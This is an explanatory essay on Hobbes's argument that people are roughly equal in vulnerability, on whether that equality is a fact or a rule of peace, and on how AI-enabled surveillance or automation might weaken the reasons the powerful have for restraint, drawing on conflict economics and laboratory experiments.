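# Hobbes's rough equality of human vulnerability, and whether AI ends it

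## What did Hobbes claim about human equality?

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who lived through the English Civil War and looked for principles that would keep a state from collapsing from within. He was an early developer of social contract theory, which justifies political order by an agreement that people have made, or would have reason to make. His version, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the claim that no one is strong enough to be safe through strength alone, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. This claim can be called rough equality of vulnerability, meaning that others, acting alone or together, can kill or ruin anyone. From this claim and a few premises about human motives, Hobbes concluded that everyone has reason to accept restraint and obey a common power.

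The condition of people who have no such power over them is the state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes it as a state of purely private judgement. Each person decides what she needs and what others owe her, and no agency has both the recognised authority to settle disputes and the force to impose its decisions. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, points out that Hobbes meant any time people lack a commonwealth, including after one breaks down, and not a primitive stage of history. Hobbes's examples were countries in civil war and the peoples of America, whom he described with what Hoekstra identifies as a stock European list of things "savages" lack. He also briefly mentioned kings who face each other across armed frontiers. He granted that the whole world had never lived this way at once.

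Hobbes's solution is a sovereign, a person or an assembly that everyone agrees to obey and that can enforce its decisions. He wanted its powers undivided and unlimited, because any limit could start a quarrel over whether the sovereign had overstepped it, and nobody would be left to settle that quarrel. He thought a sovereign was equally legitimate whether people set it up because they feared one another or submitted to a conqueror because they feared him.

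### The argument of chapter 13

Hobbes concedes that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but he argues that the differences are never large enough for one person to claim a benefit that another could not claim just as well. As for bodily strength, he says "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by "secret machination", which means plotting, or by "confederacy with others" who are in the same danger. The argument relies heavily on confederacy, because a frail man may have no chance alone against a strong one. But a strong man who threatens one neighbour usually threatens several, which gives them a reason to combine.

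Hobbes is bolder and less convincing about the mind. He claims that people are even more equal in mind than in strength, but only after setting aside science and skill with words, which few people have. He says that what is left, prudence, is only experience, which people gain at about the same rate in whatever they equally attend to. He also jokes that there is no better sign of a fair distribution than everyone being content with his share, and everyone is content with his own wisdom. The joke proves little, since he has just attributed this contentment to vanity. Hoekstra reads him more charitably, as wanting premises that hold generally and feeling free to ignore rare exceptions.

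Hobbes argues that people with similar abilities have similar hopes of getting what they want. So when two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, neither gives way, and they become enemies. Neither has to be wicked, since each is usually trying to stay alive, though Hobbes allows that some people fight for pleasure.

Property makes matters worse. Someone who plants a field or builds on good land can expect others to band together and take his harvest, and perhaps his freedom or his life. Whoever drives him out then faces the same danger.

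This leads to what Hobbes calls diffidence, meaning distrust, and distrust leads to anticipation, which means attacking first because waiting is more dangerous. He writes that the most reasonable way for people to be secure is to master as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to threaten them. A few people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Those who would happily live within modest bounds cannot survive for long against them by defence alone, so they have to expand too. Others may then find it hard to tell a frightened neighbour from an ambitious one.

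People also fight over slights, since each wants others to value him as highly as he values himself. Hobbes therefore has three main causes of quarrel: competition for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. Hoekstra considers having three causes a strength of the theory. Earlier writers had tended to describe people as basically greedy, timid, or proud, and Hobbes could answer that conflict follows on any of these views. A mixed population would probably come into conflict sooner, because the timid have more to fear when some of their neighbours are greedy or vain.

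The result is war "of every man against every man". Hobbes uses "war" for any period in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, whether or not they are fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than one or two showers. Under those conditions farming, trade, building and learning are not worth the effort, since nobody can count on keeping the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He suggests that readers who think this too dark look at their own habits. They lock their doors at night, in a country with laws and armed officers, and lock their chests against their own servants and children.

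Modern readers often see the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Hoekstra warns that this model may be too simple, because players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate by starting peacefully and then copying the other side's last move. If that worked in the state of nature, nobody would need a sovereign. He doubts that it would, because this kind of cooperation has to start with low stakes. In the state of nature, the first meeting may be a matter of killing or dying, so there may never be a second, and disabling an opponent today removes a danger tomorrow. If he is right, the ease with which people can kill each other also rules out the most obvious way to reach peace without government.

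People can still escape this condition, partly through passion and partly through reason. They fear death, want a comfortable life and hope to earn one by their work. Reason then supplies terms of peace, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. The most fundamental is to seek peace wherever there is hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second requires a person to give up his right to everything, and to keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself, provided that others are willing to do the same. No one is obliged to disarm alone, because that would make him prey to others. People therefore need a common power that punishes those who break the agreement, so that the rest can safely keep it.

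### Equality as a cause of war and a condition of peace

One role of equality in Hobbes's argument is to help explain how the war starts. If one person in a valley were plainly unbeatable, his neighbours would have little hope of taking what he had, and he would have little reason to attack them out of fear. When people have similar powers, everyone can hope to take what others have and has reason to fear being attacked. Equality is only part of the cause, because equally dangerous people with nothing to fight about might leave each other alone. In *De Cive* (1642), an earlier statement of the theory, Hobbes traced mutual fear partly to natural equality and partly to people's will to hurt one another.

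Equality also determines what sort of peace is possible. A war between unequals can end when the stronger side wins, but Hobbes wrote that the war of all against all "cannot be ended by Victory", because the combatants are equal and every conqueror remains in danger from the next rival. He thought it would be a miracle if even the strongest reached old age. Anticipation is an attempt to leave nobody who could do harm, and equality prevents it from succeeding. Peace on equal terms is therefore the best that anyone can get, including people who would have preferred to rule, so nobody can sensibly hold out for more.

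Hobbes also considered cases where people are not equally vulnerable. In *De Cive*, he argued that our right to protect ourselves as we see fit comes from our danger, and that our danger comes from our equality. But someone who already has another person in his power may demand obedience, as a conqueror may from the conquered, a healthy man from a sick one, or an adult from a child. Hobbes thought it would be absurd to let the weaker party go, only to face him later as a strong enemy. He concluded that in the state of nature "a sure and irresistible Power confers the right of Dominion" over those who cannot resist. The same argument gave everyone a reason to accept equal restraint a page earlier, but it gives the stronger party no such reason here, because the weaker party cannot hurt him.

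This was an unusual use of equality in the 1640s and 1650s. Hoekstra places Hobbes between two contemporaries. Richard Overton, a radical pamphleteer, started from natural equality and argued for more rights for the people and less authority for the king. Robert Filmer, a royalist, denied natural equality because he thought it was the main foundation of popular rebellion. Hobbes accepted something like Overton's premise, but he held that people are miserable because they are naturally free and equal, and his view of obedience was closer to Filmer's.

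### Vulnerability, ability and standing

In discussions of Hobbes, "equality" can refer to three claims that are easily confused. Equal vulnerability is about what others can do to a person. Equal ability is about what a person can do with her strength, cleverness or experience. Equal standing is about how people should treat each other, and in particular whether anyone may claim privileges over the rest by nature.

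"They are equalls who can doe equall things one against the other", Hobbes wrote in *De Cive*, and since killing is the greatest thing anyone can do to another, people who can kill each other are equals. This inference is too quick if he means equality in general. A general and his cook are about equally easy to kill, but the general is much better at commanding armies. Two people may also have the same talents but differ in how vulnerable they are, because one lives behind walls and guards and the other sleeps in a field. And a newborn baby can threaten nobody, yet most people now think she has the same moral standing as an adult.

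Of the three, equal ability seems the least necessary to Hobbes's argument. War requires that people be able to hurt each other and think they have a chance of winning. Vanity can make them think so even when their talents differ, as Hobbes's remarks about wisdom suggest. *A "Levelling fancy"*, a Macquarie University thesis on Hobbes and civic equality, argues instead that mental equality bears most directly on the social contract, and that Hobbes relies on it most when he discusses the laws of nature. That may well be true of the laws of nature, but the war in chapter 13 would still break out among people of unequal intelligence, provided that the less intelligent could kill and did not see themselves as inferior.

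It is harder to say how equal standing fits into Hobbes's claim, because he also made it a law of nature that people acknowledge each other as equals, and Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, sets out a reading in which natural equality is not a description at all. Equal standing does not follow from equal vulnerability by itself. In *De Cive*, the sick man and the child are much more vulnerable than the stronger party, and Hobbes let the stronger party rule.

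### People die, sleep and cannot watch everyone

Equal vulnerability rests on ordinary facts about bodies. Hobbes called the human frame "brittle" because when people die, their strength and wisdom die with them. People also sleep, and one person cannot watch everyone. Hobbes remarked how hard it is to guard against an attacker, even one with few men and little equipment.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart restated the point without Hobbes's pessimism. In the "Laws and Morals" chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he listed human vulnerability and "approximate equality" as separate truisms. By approximate equality he meant that no individual is powerful enough to dominate others for more than a short period without cooperation, noting that "even the strongest must sleep at times".

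The words about cooperation matter because tyrants would otherwise be an obvious counterexample. Many rulers have dominated millions of people for decades, but they depended on soldiers, guards and tax collectors, which left them vulnerable to those people. Hobbes's sovereign is vulnerable in the same way. He sleeps like anyone else, and his power consists largely in other people's willingness to obey him.

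Hart called these facts contingent, meaning that they might have been otherwise and might one day change. Some animals, for example, have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind. If a few people had been immensely strong and needed little rest, they would have had much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. Hart thought law enforcement would suffer too, because punishment works when those who support the rules are together stronger than those who break them. If some people were vastly more powerful than the rest, the weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their protection.

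### Two kinds of social contract theory

How much such a change would matter depends on the agreement's purpose. Contractarianism is a social contract theory in which each party agrees because restraint serves its own interests. Chapters 13 and 14 of *Leviathan* fit this description well, since Hobbes holds there that whatever a person does voluntarily, he does for some good to himself. In such a theory, the terms depend on what each party could expect without an agreement. Someone who has nothing to fear from the others and nothing to gain from their cooperation has no reason to join.

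Contractualism, by contrast, requires terms that can be justified to each person as a moral equal, whatever that person's power. A contractualist can admit that a strong party would profit from exploiting a weak one and still reject the arrangement, because nobody could justify it to the weaker party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the social contract method as an appeal to what suitably situated "rational, free, and equal persons" would agree to. Both kinds of theory fit that definition, but contractarians who follow Hobbes base that equality on people's actual powers, while contractualists take it as a moral starting point.

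AI might change the facts about human bodies that Hobbes relied on. Software does not sleep, and people can copy it. AI systems might let a ruler watch far more people than any number of guards could. They might also replace the guards, removing the danger that the guards will turn on him. Could such systems make a person, group or AI system an invulnerable actor, one that its victims have no realistic way to hurt in return? Invulnerability comes in degrees, so we also need to ask how much of it would be enough to matter. Would the strong then still have a reason to accept restraint? If not, could a political order based on agreement survive?

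## Is equal vulnerability a fact or a rule?

Hobbes's claim that nature has made people equal may be a statement of fact or a rule. If it is a statement of fact, it describes human bodies and minds, and a technology that changed what people can do to each other could make it false. If it is a rule, it tells people who want peace how to treat each other. Evidence that people are unequal would not refute such a rule, just as differences in drivers' reflexes do not refute the rule that everyone stops at a red light.

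The factual reading is more familiar. *Equality and Unsociability* (2023), a book chapter, says that all adult men and women in the state of nature have roughly equal powers. That fits the opening words of chapter 13 of *Leviathan* and the argument about war that follows.

It is less clear which powers count. Hobbes's claim in chapter 13 concerns the faculties of body and mind, and *Hobbes and the Question of Power* quotes a passage in which he separates those faculties from the powers people acquire by using them, such as riches, authority and friends. A rifle or an AI system would presumably belong with the riches, so no machine could falsify his claim if it is read literally. But a man protected by automated guards is safe from neighbours who cannot reach him, even though his body is as fragile as theirs. The argument depends on what people can do to each other with everything they have,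 and technology can change that.

### The ninth law of nature

The best evidence for the rule reading is in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*. Hobbes's eighth law of nature forbids showing hatred or contempt, because doing so provokes fights. He then takes up Aristotle's view that some people are naturally fit to command and others to serve. Hobbes replies that hardly anyone is foolish enough to prefer being governed by others. He adds that people who think themselves wise seldom win fights against people who distrust their own wisdom.

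Hobbes has already claimed in chapter 13 that people are equal, but here he also considers the possibility that they are not. If nature has made people equal, they should acknowledge it, and if it has made them unequal, they will still think themselves equal and "will not enter into conditions of Peace" except on equal terms. Everyone has reason to seek peace, so everyone has reason to grant those terms. The ninth law therefore requires each person to acknowledge every other as his equal by nature, and Hobbes calls breaking it pride. The tenth law applies the same idea to rights by forbidding anyone entering into peace to keep a right that he would not let everyone else keep.

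In the argument from inequality, Hobbes replaces his premise about people's ability to kill one another with a premise about pride, that people overrate themselves and would rather fight than accept a low rank. The rule therefore still depends on facts, though not on anyone's strength.

The chief defender of the rule reading is Hoekstra, in "Hobbesian Equality", in *Hobbes Today*, edited by Lloyd (2013). He finds the rule even earlier, in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic*, which Hobbes completed in 1640. Hobbes concludes there that because the weak can kill the strong, people "ought to admit amongst themselves equality", not that they are equal. He asserts equality outright only near the end of the chapter.

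*De Cive* supports both readings. Its first chapter defines equals as those who can do equal things against each other, which looks like a statement of fact. Hoekstra cites a critic, James Tyrrell, who mocked this definition in 1692. Tyrrell recalled a pope said to have choked on a fly in his drink, and wrote that if the fly had done it on purpose, Hobbes's definition would have made the two equals. In the third chapter, however, Hobbes gives the two-sided argument again, with a slightly different reason. Unequal people will fight over who is to rule, so peace requires that they regard each other as equals.

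Hobbes later moved further from the factual claim. When he revised *Leviathan* for the Latin edition of 1668, he dropped two flat statements that all men are equal, one of them from the discussion of the ninth law. Hoekstra thinks the revised passage shows that Hobbes's real aim was to deny that nature has ranked people.

### Did Hobbes believe that people are equal?

Hobbes divided human nature into strength, experience, reason and passion, and Hoekstra finds him admitting natural inequality in all four. Hobbes thought that old people are usually more prudent than the young because they have seen more, and that people with quick imaginations learn more in the same time. He also thought that some people are born foolish and that some are too stubborn to live in any society. François Peleau, a young French correspondent, objected to Hobbes's claim of equality on similar grounds in a letter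 of 1656, citing people who are ill, insane, foolish, small or extremely timid. A friend reported that Hobbes answered him point by point. Peleau then thanked Hobbes for a lesson in which, he said, the public had no part, which may mean that Hobbes told him something he had kept out of print.

A defender of the factual reading can say that small differences do not matter when the stakes are life and death. Hoekstra tests this with two imaginary fighters. Suppose that whenever Alpha fights someone like Gamma, Alpha has a one in ten chance of dying and his opponent has a nine in ten chance. If Alpha has to fight such an opponent every day, he will more likely than not be dead within a week, even though he is the stronger man, because his chance of surviving seven fights is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

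This still does not make the two men equal. As Hoekstra points out, people do not treat death as infinitely bad, which would make any real chance of it as bad as any other. If they did, they would never cross a busy road to buy sweeter fruit. Hobbes did not think this way either, since he allowed that people sometimes prefer death to dishonour. The example does show that Alpha and Gamma both have reason to prefer living under a government. Hobbes needs this preference to justify the state, and people can share it without being equally strong, clever or hard to kill.

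Hoekstra argues that Hobbes asserted equality in order to bring it about. Hobbes's Latin verb for "acknowledge" was *agnoscere*, which Roman lawyers also used when a man acknowledged a son. The man might be recognising his own child or adopting somebody else's, and either way the child became his son. Acknowledging an equal could work the same way. The rule need not require sincere belief, and it could hardly do so, because Hobbes thought that nobody can believe something on command. A proud man can satisfy the rule by keeping his opinion of himself to himself and claiming no privileges because of it.

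Curran (2012), in *Hobbes on Equality*, accepts that Hobbes used equality as a means to peace but argues that he also believed in it. She finds his remarks strikingly egalitarian compared with those of the leading royalist writers of his day. Hoekstra's history makes the contrast look less sharp. He quotes conservative pamphleteers of the 1640s who readily granted that everyone is equal or free by nature, and denied only that this gave subjects a claim against their king. Roman lawyers and several Church Fathers had long before held that people are naturally equal or free. Still, Curran may well be right about Hobbes's own opinion, which would explain why he kept asserting natural equality when he had an argument that didn't need it. On her view, the second half of the ninth law would be a fallback for readers who weren't persuaded that people are equal.

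Hobbes wrote the ninth law so that even people who disagreed with him about natural equality would have to accept equal terms. So the basis of the rule matters more here than the dispute over what he believed.

Izukura, in *Hobbes on Human Equality*, a study written in Japanese, combines parts of both readings. Izukura takes Hobbes to be making a normative claim about a real weakness that people share but lose sight of in ordinary life. Hobbes's list of human powers in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* helps explain why. Riches, eloquence and reputation count as power mostly because they get other people to help. A rich man feels superior to his servants, but a large part of his superiority consists of their service. If everyone stopped helping everyone else, as in a war of all against all, he would lose most of that superiority and find himself about as weak as they are.

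Izukura says that Hobbes's scheme can secure peace "as long as human conditions do not change radically". The analysis of power suggests that machines could bring about such a change. If a man's machines kept feeding and guarding him after all his servants had left, imagining a war of all against all would no longer show him that he was weak.

### Genetics, AI and the wrong kind of evidence

Risse asks whether population genetics or general AI (AI with a broad, human-like range of abilities) might undermine philosophical ideas about equality. He sets out a reading of Hobbes in which people should acknowledge each other as equals for the sake of peace, even though they are not equal by nature.

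If Hobbes meant equality as a rule, a discovery about ability could not refute him by itself. If geneticists found large inherited differences in some talent, or an AI system outperformed every human at every intellectual task, that would somewhat weaken the factual reading, at least for his claims about the mind. It would not affect the rule, because Hobbes had already allowed that people might be unequal and argued that they should be treated as equals anyway.

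Such a discovery might even make the rule more necessary. Hobbes thought that Aristotle's doctrine of natural rank should not be taught even if it were true, because it gives people pretexts for disturbing the peace. People who believe in a natural ranking tend to put themselves near the top, and the people they rank below themselves tend to reject it. Better evidence of differences would give the proud better pretexts but would probably not make anyone else more willing to obey.

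An AI system that is better than everyone at mathematics gives nobody a new reason to submit to it or to its owner. But an AI system that let its owner win any fight would affect the reason behind the rule, because the people he wanted to govern could no longer punish him for treating them as inferiors.

### Infants, the frail and the disabled

Infants fit the claim that people are roughly equal in vulnerability, since others can easily kill them. But people have no reason to fear a neighbour merely because he is easy to hurt, so Hobbes needs something close to the stronger claim that anyone can also kill or ruin others, to which infants are an obvious exception.

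In the *Elements*, Hobbes limited his comparison to people "of mature age", which excludes infants. Hoekstra warns that too many such limits would reduce the claim to a truism. If it covers only people of similar age, health and education, it amounts to little more than the claim that similar people are similar.

The frail fit Hobbes's claim better than they may seem to, because a bedridden man can still plot and ask his friends for help. But if he can threaten a strong neighbour only through his friends, he is dangerous only as long as they stand by him. As Hoekstra notes, an argument that relies on groups to make people equal implies that the individuals are not equal.

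Hobbes's claim that people are roughly equally dangerous may hold for some disabled people but not others. Someone who cannot walk may be an excellent strategist, and so as dangerous as anyone by Hobbes's standard. Someone with a profound intellectual disability may be unable to plot or form an alliance. Hobbes can reply that his premises only need to hold for most people, which is Hoekstra's general defence of him. This is enough to explain a war, since a few harmless people would not stop the rest from fighting, but it doesn't establish how the rest should treat the harmless people.

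Hobbes tells every person to acknowledge every other as an equal and mentions no exceptions, but his reason for the rule does not directly apply to infants, who do not think themselves anyone's equals and cannot turn down an offer of peace. At most, Hobbes could say that other people will turn it down for them. He knew that people fight over slights to their relatives and friends as well as to themselves, and few parents would accept a peace that left their children unprotected. That would cover most infants and many disabled adults, but not an orphan with no relatives or a person whose family had abandoned her.

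### What if the strong do not need peace?

The ninth law gives the strong a reason to accept equal terms: the weak will not make peace on any others. This is a reason only if the strong lose something when the weak refuse, and normally they do. Tenants who feel despised can burn the crops, run away or stop working, even if they could not win a fight. A landowner with fifty armed men might be certain of beating his tenants and still not want to do it every harvest. So the rule can hold even where one side is much stronger.

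Now suppose that the landowner does not need the tenants' labour and that they cannot reach him or his crops. They may still refuse to make peace except as equals, but he has no reason to care, because he already has all the peace he wants. Hobbes's argument for the ninth law therefore gives him no reason to follow it. Hobbes in effect admitted this in *De Cive* when he wrote that irresistible power confers a right to rule.

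Hobbes condemned cruelty even in the state of nature, where people may otherwise do whatever they think their safety requires. He objected to it because hurting people without reason tends to lead to war, in a passage Hoekstra quotes in his earlier essay. If the tenants are unable to fight a war, this objection fails to protect them, as does the argument for the ninth law.

Hobbes also said that the laws of nature are commands of God, so a believer could conclude that they bind the landowner regardless of what his tenants can do to him. This is the strongest reply within Hobbes's system. But in chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes based God's right to rule over people on irresistible power. The landowner would then have to obey the laws because God is stronger than he is, and this will not persuade a landowner who does not believe in God.

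Baruch Spinoza, a Dutch philosopher about forty years younger than Hobbes, accepted the connection between right and power more openly than Hobbes did. He wrote in the *Theologico-Political Treatise* (1670) that everything in nature has as much right as it has power, so that big fish eat small ones by natural right. In a letter of 1674 he explained that he differed from Hobbes in thinking that people keep their natural right after they form a state, and that a ruler has a right over his subjects only so far as his power exceeds theirs. *Hobbes and Spinoza on natural equality and political equilibrium* (2025), a chapter in a collection on the *Treatise*, discusses both philosophers.

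This difference matters while the subjects are dangerous to the ruler. Hobbes's subjects owe obedience because they have made a covenant, even when they could get away with resisting. Spinoza's subjects have more leverage, because a ruler who outrages enough of them gives them a reason to unite against him, and his right shrinks as his power does. But if they could never unite effectively, Spinoza would have no grounds to say that the ruler had exceeded his right. Hobbes could still cite the ninth law, but he could give the ruler no reason to obey it.

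Hoekstra says that Hobbes's argument depends on there being no natural inequalities that are "overwhelming, widespread, and manifest". If an advantage is large but not overwhelming, the weak can still do the strong serious harm if the strong refuse equal terms. If only one person has an overwhelming advantage, the others remain vulnerable to one another and still need the rule of equality among themselves. And if the advantage is not manifest, the strong cannot count on it. Hobbes remarked in the *Elements* that people usually find out who is stronger only by fighting, so someone with an overwhelming but untested advantage might still prefer equal terms to a fight.

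## How unequal must power be before restraint stops paying?

A small model roughly illustrates how strong the landowner with fifty armed men would have to become before he had no reason to leave his tenants alone. The numbers are invented, and the model does not come from published work.

Suppose that a strong party gains *g* by preying on weaker people. There is a probability *p* of a reprisal, which would cost it *L*. It also forgoes *c*, the value of the work, trade or loyalty it would otherwise have had from them. If it cares only about its expected gains, restraint pays when

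*pL* + *c* > *g*

With *g* = 10, *L* = 1,000 and no cooperation to lose, the expected loss from reprisal equals the gain when *p* is 1 per cent. If cooperation is worth 4, the expected loss from reprisal only has to match the remaining 6, so the break-even probability falls to 0.6 per cent. If cooperation is worth more than 10, restraint is the better choice even when the weak cannot strike back.

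So a strong party can have reason to show restraint even when the weak are far from its equals in a fight. If it would escape reprisal 98 times in 100, it would still lose on average by preying on them, as long as the harm from a reprisal is a hundred times what it hoped to gain.

### Numbers, secrecy and dependence

Small chances of reprisal add up when many people have a grievance. Suppose that each of *n* people has a 0.01 per cent chance of successfully carrying out a reprisal, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which passes 1 per cent with 101 people. If the strong party cuts each person's chance tenfold, it takes 1,006 people. The strong party can therefore lose the whole benefit of that protection by wronging ten times as many people.

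The assumption that attackers succeed or fail independently matters a lot here. If one wall stops them all, a thousand attackers may be hardly more dangerous than ten.

Hobbes's answer to a strong enemy is to act together, but a confederacy has to avoid discovery. If each member has a probability *d* of giving it away, a group of 20 stays secret with probability (1 − *d*)²⁰. This probability is 67 per cent when *d* is 2 per cent, and 1 per cent when *d* is 20 per cent. If the group would succeed half the time when it stayed secret, *p* is about 33 per cent in the first case and just under 0.6 per cent in the second, even though its members are equally strong and angry in both. The second figure is too low to deter the strong party even when cooperation is worth 4.

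Each of the three terms on the left of the inequality can shrink independently. Guards and surveillance reduce *p*. *c* is small for settlers who want a people's land but not their labour. *L* shrinks when the strong party can replace whatever a reprisal destroys, and if *L* were 50 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would be 20 per cent. AI might reduce *p* by watching and guarding, and *c* by doing the work. For a software agent, copying might reduce *L*. But reducing one term does not always make restraint stop paying, since a ruler whom no assassin can reach may still need someone to bring in the harvest.

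In the model, restraint brings complete safety, but Hobbes feared that a peaceful man's neighbours might attack him anyway, out of fear or for glory. If a restrained party still faces a probability *q* of attack, only the difference between *p* and *q* deters it, because people who would attack regardless give it no reason for restraint. With *q* at 0.5 per cent and no cooperation at stake, *p* has to reach 1.5 per cent before restraint is worthwhile.

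The value of *p* is not fixed either, because the weak may be able to retaliate but decide not to. Baliga and Sjöström (2016), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, analyse a bargaining game in which either player can challenge the existing division of a resource, which commits them to fight unless the other side makes a concession. They find that players become more hawkish when conflict would be more damaging, because they stand to gain more from a challenge. So the prospect of a more destructive war does not necessarily protect the weak, since the strong may expect them to give way out of fear.

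### The paradox of power

In economists' models of anarchy, each side chooses how much to spend on fighting, so the danger the weak pose depends partly on how hard they try. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer used such a model to explain why poorer or smaller sides often gain on richer ones, which he called the paradox of power. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) explain in *The Paradox of Power* that the poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into conflict. The richer side gains on the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough.

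Decisiveness has an exact meaning here. If the two sides spend *F*₁ and *F*₂ on fighting, the first side's share of the spoils is

*F*₁ᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ)

where *m* is the decisiveness parameter. When *m* is 1, a side that spends twice as much as its opponent takes 67 per cent. When *m* is 4, it takes 94 per cent. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, treats this parameter as crucial to the outcome and extends the analysis to strikes, lawsuits and crime.

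In an invented example, a rich side has 30 units of resources and a poor side has 10. Each divides its resources between production and fighting, and the formula then determines each side's share of their combined output. The table shows the result when each side chooses its best division given the other's choice.

| | Rich side ends with | Poor side ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Both produce and keep their own | 30 | 10 |
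| They fight, *m* = 1 | 10 | 10 |
| They fight, *m* = 4 | 12.7 | 3.5 |

When *m* is 1, the poor side puts all 10 of its units into fighting. The rich side also puts 10 units into fighting and produces 20, which the two sides split equally. The rich side would much prefer a peace in which each keeps its own wealth, but the poor side would gain nothing from it and so can hold out for better terms. When *m* is 4, starting wealth is the same but fighting is more decisive. The rich side spends about 14 units on fighting and takes 79 per cent of the rest, so it goes from 3 times as rich as the poor side to 3.7 times. Now the poor side also has reason to accept a peace that leaves it with a third of its neighbour's wealth.

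Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, shows that two parties can cooperate without property rights even if they meet only once, but that one can still dominate the other. He finds that, other things being equal, a party with more resources has less power, if those resources are valued by how productive they are. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey chapter, likewise notes that a party's share can fall as its productivity rises. A skilled farmer gives up more output than an unskilled one for each hour he spends on guard. This complicates the role of *c*, because the strong have a reason to keep a useful person alive and working, but not to leave him his harvest.

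In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), Piccione and Rubinstein go further and remove the fighting. Everyone in their model knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger person can take a weaker person's goods without losing anything. If the goods are houses, the strongest person takes his favorite, the next strongest takes his favorite of those left, and so on until the weakest gets whatever remains. Nobody then wants a weaker person's house, so the arrangement is stable. It is also efficient in the economist's sense, because no change would help one person without hurting another.

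In the jungle, *p* and *c* in the restraint inequality are both zero, so any gain is worth taking, and the strong stop only when they have all they want. The jungle is peaceful and orderly, though nobody has agreed to anything. But the basic model has no alliances, so it excludes the confederacy that Hobbes thought would always threaten the strongest. It also has no production, so nobody has a reason to spare a worker.

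People are not always better off when they can hurt one another more easily. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is hard and a few arms are enough to deter it. As attacking gets easier, their welfare falls to its lowest point somewhere in the middle of the range, then rises again.

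### Laboratory states of nature

Economists have tried some of these models on volunteers playing for money. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects to test the paradox of power (*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, 1998). Players divided an endowment between production and fighting, and the formula above determined each player's share of the joint product. In the survey *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, Abbink counts twelve treatments in these experiments, varying the inequality of the endowments, the value of *m* (1 or 4), and whether players kept the same partner.

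The theory correctly predicted when the poorer players would gain. Players also fought harder when *m* was high. Overall they fought a little less than was in their self-interest, especially with a fixed partner, which Durham and colleagues consider consistent with learning to cooperate. When the theory predicted that the poorer players would put everything into fighting, they generally held something back.

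Carter and Anderton (2001) tested a model with an explicit threshold. One player divided her resources between production and fortification. The other saw her choice and then divided his between production and attack. In theory, the attacker leaves her alone while his weapons are weak. Once their effectiveness passes a critical value, he puts all his resources into attack, and at still higher values he divides them between attack and production. Abbink reports that attackers chose the most profitable reply 86.3 per cent of the time, and that more than half of all outcomes matched the prediction exactly. If real conflicts resemble this game, restraint may hold until a modest improvement in weapons ends it, rather than fade gradually as an advantage grows.

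Powell and Wilson (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles*, gave their subjects much more freedom. In groups of six, people earned endowments in a quiz, could put them into attack or defence or keep them, and could attack each other at any moment. Groups realised between 14 and 71 per cent of their potential earnings, and some learned to cooperate while others got worse. A group that realises 71 per cent is doing better than Hobbes's description of life without government suggests, though a quiet group may still be at war in his sense. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, then let people pool their resources in groups. This did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse, which gives some reason to doubt that the weak combine only for protection.

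The subjects in these experiments are typically students who can lose at most a session's earnings, so *L* is tiny, and the law protects them when they go home. The experiments are good at isolating the effect of one change, such as more decisive fighting, on people who want money and face a rival, but they are a poor guide to what people do when they might be killed in their sleep, which is the case Hobbes cared about most.

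Experiments with students can still be useful for studying the other terms in the inequality. Abbink and Pezzini (2005) set one governor over seven citizens, who could overthrow him if at least five rebelled. Failed rebels paid a fine. Greedy governors were very likely to fall, but citizens rebelled less when the governor punished failed revolts or restricted communication. In survey data the researchers also analysed, such policies made people more willing to revolt, so repression can apparently protect a ruler even while it angers people.

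Cason and Mui studied a game in which a ruler could rob either of two groups and would fail only if both groups' leaders challenged him. Repeating the game over a long horizon reduced the rate of robbery from 93.5 to 67.4 per cent. Private messages between the leaders, sent before the ruler chose, worked better than public announcements that he could hear. The researchers suggest that public messages help the ruler to divide his opponents.

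The weak may also stop resisting before they lose the power to. Abbink, Masclet and Mirza (2006) found in an experiment on riots that greater inequality between two groups led to less rioting. They thought resignation was the most likely cause. Fear of counterattack did not explain the result, since it hardly changed when they reshuffled the groups every round. In other games, however, people fight far more than it pays them to. Abbink and Brandts (2006) had three players represent a region seeking independence from a majority of six. Conflict broke out in 38 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the treatment, although a compromise would have served both sides better. Once conflict broke out, the players spent more than four times the predicted amount on fighting. A stronger group would therefore have more reason to leave alone a people known for fighting at a loss than the simple model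 implies.

A game by McBride and Skaperdas (2009) somewhat supports Hoekstra's doubt that repeated meetings would bring peace. Peace paid each player 20 a round. A fight gave each an even chance of winning 40 or losing 30, and the winner received 100 in every later round while the loser received nothing. Players fought 27 per cent of the time when there was no later round, and 66 per cent of the time when each round had a 75 per cent chance of leading to another. So a strong party that values its future may be more tempted to crush a rival if one victory would end the rivalry for good.

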